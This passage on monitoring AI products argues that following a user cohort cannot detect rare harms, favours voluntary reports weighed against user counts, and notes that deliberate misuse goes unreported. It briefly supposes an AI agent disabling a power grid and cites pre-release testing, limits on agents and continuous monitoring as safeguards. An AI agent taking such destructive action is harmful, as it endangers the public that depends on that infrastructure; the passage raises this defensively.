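A cohort of 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including a case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Among 900 million users, the same harm would affect 9,000 people. Voluntary reports are better suited to harms this rare, particularly if the provider publishes the number of users. Lareb based its warnings about a rare clotting disorder after COVID-19 vaccination on such reports, which it compared with the number of vaccinations given.

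Follow-up is even less suitable for a catastrophe that could happen suddenly and only once, such as an AI agent disabling a power grid. Months without an accident among ordinary users would be little evidence about that risk, and a questionnaire sent afterwards would be too late to prevent it. Companies and governments have to guard against such dangers by testing systems before release, limiting what agents can do, and monitoring security continuously.

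The questionnaires would also miss deliberate misuse, because a fraudster has no reason to report it and the victims may not be in the cohort.
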